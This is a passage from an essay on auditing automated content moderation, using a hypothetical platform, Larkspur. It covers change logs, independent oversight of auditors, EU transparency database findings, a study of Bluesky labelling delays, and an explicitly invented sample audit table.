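Many failures will begin with a change, so Larkspur should record every new model, threshold, block list and reviewer instruction, with the reason, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. A new version can start on a small share of posts while the old one remains ready to use. To reverse a bad change, staff must also find and recheck the decisions it affected, so the record of every decision needs to include the version number. When a measure suddenly jumps, Pinterest labels the same sample again and sends the cases that most affect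 the result to experts. This helps distinguish a real change in the posts from a fault in the labelling.

An incident record should state when the problem began, who noticed it, how many people it affected, what staff reversed and whether they told the people affected. Staff should also record errors that someone caught in time, because they may miss the next one.

### Who can check the auditors

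Internal auditors can see every post, score and reviewer's note, but they work for the company whose performance they measure. Agarwal and colleagues note that the company also controls the sample size, the definitions and the standard for granting appeals. A smaller sample gives a wider margin of error, which makes failure harder to prove. Larkspur's auditors should report to its board, and an outside statistician should set the sample sizes in advance.

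A regulator can demand records that a company or police force would prefer to keep private, but it rarely inspects them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited Essex Police in November 2025. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says the force had already paused its cameras by then. The audit mainly made the pause public and required the force to reduce the risks before resuming. Campaigners had raised concerns earlier. Big Brother Watch obtained the force's equality assessment through a freedom of information request, and Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that the assessment relied on tests of other algorithms.

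Courts can compel testimony and order a remedy. The trial in Boston over pro-Palestinian activists revealed how officials had worked through more than 5,000 names. But a court usually examines one dispute, long after the harm has happened, and only if somebody knows enough to sue.

Independent researchers can study many decisions at once if they get the data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) describe hard-to-find forms, restrictive criteria and slow, vague replies. A detailed EU procedure has applied since October 2025, so access may have improved. Tessa, Amram and colleagues also propose using the original data to check platforms' public reports.

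Most of these checks don't apply to secret security systems. People who don't know that a system flagged them cannot appeal or sue, so appeals and lawsuits can't provide even a minimum count of errors. Agencies have a good reason to hide the names on a watchlist and the signs that trigger a flag, but a terrorist would probably gain little from knowing that analysts reject 75% of false flags. An agency could publish its catch rate, the size of the test and the number of suspensions, while inspectors with security clearance choose the seeded items and examine the cases.

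Besides having clearance, inspectors should be able to run their own searches and tests instead of relying on what an agency tells them. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the intelligence agencies and has inspectors with access to their records. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully kept personal data for years. The Commissioner had learned of the problem in 2019, when MI5 reported it.

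### What the EU's moderation database reveals

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database each time they restrict content. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, covering March to October 2024. They examined whether moderation had changed around the European elections.

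The one clear sign of it that the researchers found came from September, when LinkedIn acted on many comments that were about 45 days old, recorded them as election misinformation and marked nearly all the decisions as manual. They could conclude this only because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category. On average, platforms used a catch-all category for 41% of their decisions.

Some entries in the database are implausible. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions, with no delay between publication and action. On a single day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements that dated the moderation before the post. Facebook often acted almost exactly a month after publication, which could mean that staff reviewed posts in batches or that software ran on a schedule. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but recorded no fully automated decisions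 in the database.

An outsider can therefore use the database to count decisions, compare timing and find contradictions, but not to judge whether a removal was right, because the post itself is missing. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) assessed the database's format against ten questions and found nothing that would let a reader reconstruct the decision from the record. The paper does not call this a defect, since the database must exclude personal data. But the gap means that Larkspur's private records have to contain much more than its published statement.

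The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy, but Agarwal and colleagues note that it does not define "accuracy". A company can therefore base its figure on the outcomes of appeals, and improve that figure by rejecting more appeals.

### Labelling delay on Bluesky

Singh and colleagues had better data because Bluesky's posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them are both public. They examined 10.7 million labels on posts from 2025 and measured the time from each post to its label. They reasoned that labels appearing within seconds must have come from software, while delays of hours or days suggested human involvement.

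| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays | Share of sampled posts the researchers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 5.5 seconds | 2.8 to 9.8 seconds | 100% |
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 3.0 to 9.1 seconds | 80% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 3.6 to 20.5 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 4.0 to 47.0 days | 67% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4 to 15.7 days | 51% |

Bluesky reports that people apply the last three labels, which supports the method, but nobody outside the company can verify this. The short delays are convincing evidence of automation, because no team could read millions of posts within seconds.

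The long delays are much weaker evidence of careful review, because a reviewer may spend only ten seconds on a post that went unreported for ten days. Half of the removals came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after posting, which the study treats as a sign of human oversight. But only 31,000 of the about 210,000 removed posts were distinct, so one person may have approved thousands of copies at once, or a script may have removed them overnight.

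The researchers also disagreed with the slower labels more often, judging 76% of the posts with slow labels unsafe, compared with 90% of those with fast ones. Most of the slow labels in the sample were on replies, which the researchers read without the rest of the conversation, so Bluesky's moderators may have had good reasons that the researchers could not see. Among posts that were not replies, the figures were closer, at 88% for slow labels and 92% for fast ones.

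Measuring delay also leaves out posts that nobody reviewed. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 27 unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22%. With only 27 cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 11% to 41%. All six had automated labels. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 posts with the kinds of harm it leaves to human reviewers, probably because no one had reported them.

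### A one-page audit record

Larkspur's auditors could fill in a page like this every quarter. The figures are invented.

| Item | Result | Limit set in advance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Classifier 4.2, with a new threshold since 3 August | No change without a test | Test passed; version 4.1 ready for rollback |
| False flags | 730 of 1,000 sampled flags (73%; interval 70% to 76%) | 80% | Continue |
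| Catch rate, English | 150 of 200 seeded items (75%; 69% to 81%) | At least 70% | Add 400 items within a month |
| Catch rate, Urdu | 55 of 100 seeded items (55%; 45% to 65%) | At least 70% | Classifier off for Urdu; rely on users' reports |
| Wrongful clearance rate, English | 10 of 200 seeded items (5%; 3% to 9%) | 10% | Continue |
| Disputed answers | Experts split on 30 of the 200 English false positives | None | Rewrite the guidance on two slogans |
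| Missed material | None in 3,000 random posts, so up to 0.1%; two near the threshold; seven from outside reports | No testable limit | Add all nine to the test set |
| Delay | Reviewers opened 96% of flags on time; the longest wait was 61 hours | 95% on time; none over 48 hours | Hire a second Arabic reviewer for weekends |
| Harm after action | 31 lawful posts down for a median of three days; one police visit that found no threat | Every penalty cancelled within a day of reversal | Two penalties still active; cancel them and apologise |
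| Incidents | One fingerprint blocked a news clip for five hours | Withdrawal within one hour | Change the alert that nobody saw; tell all 1,140 users |
| Outside check | A university team disagreed with 24 of 300 decisions | Experts review every disagreement | Publish the results with the next error rates |
| Approval | The head of audit, who reports to the board | Nobody on the moderation team may sign | Continue, except in Urdu |
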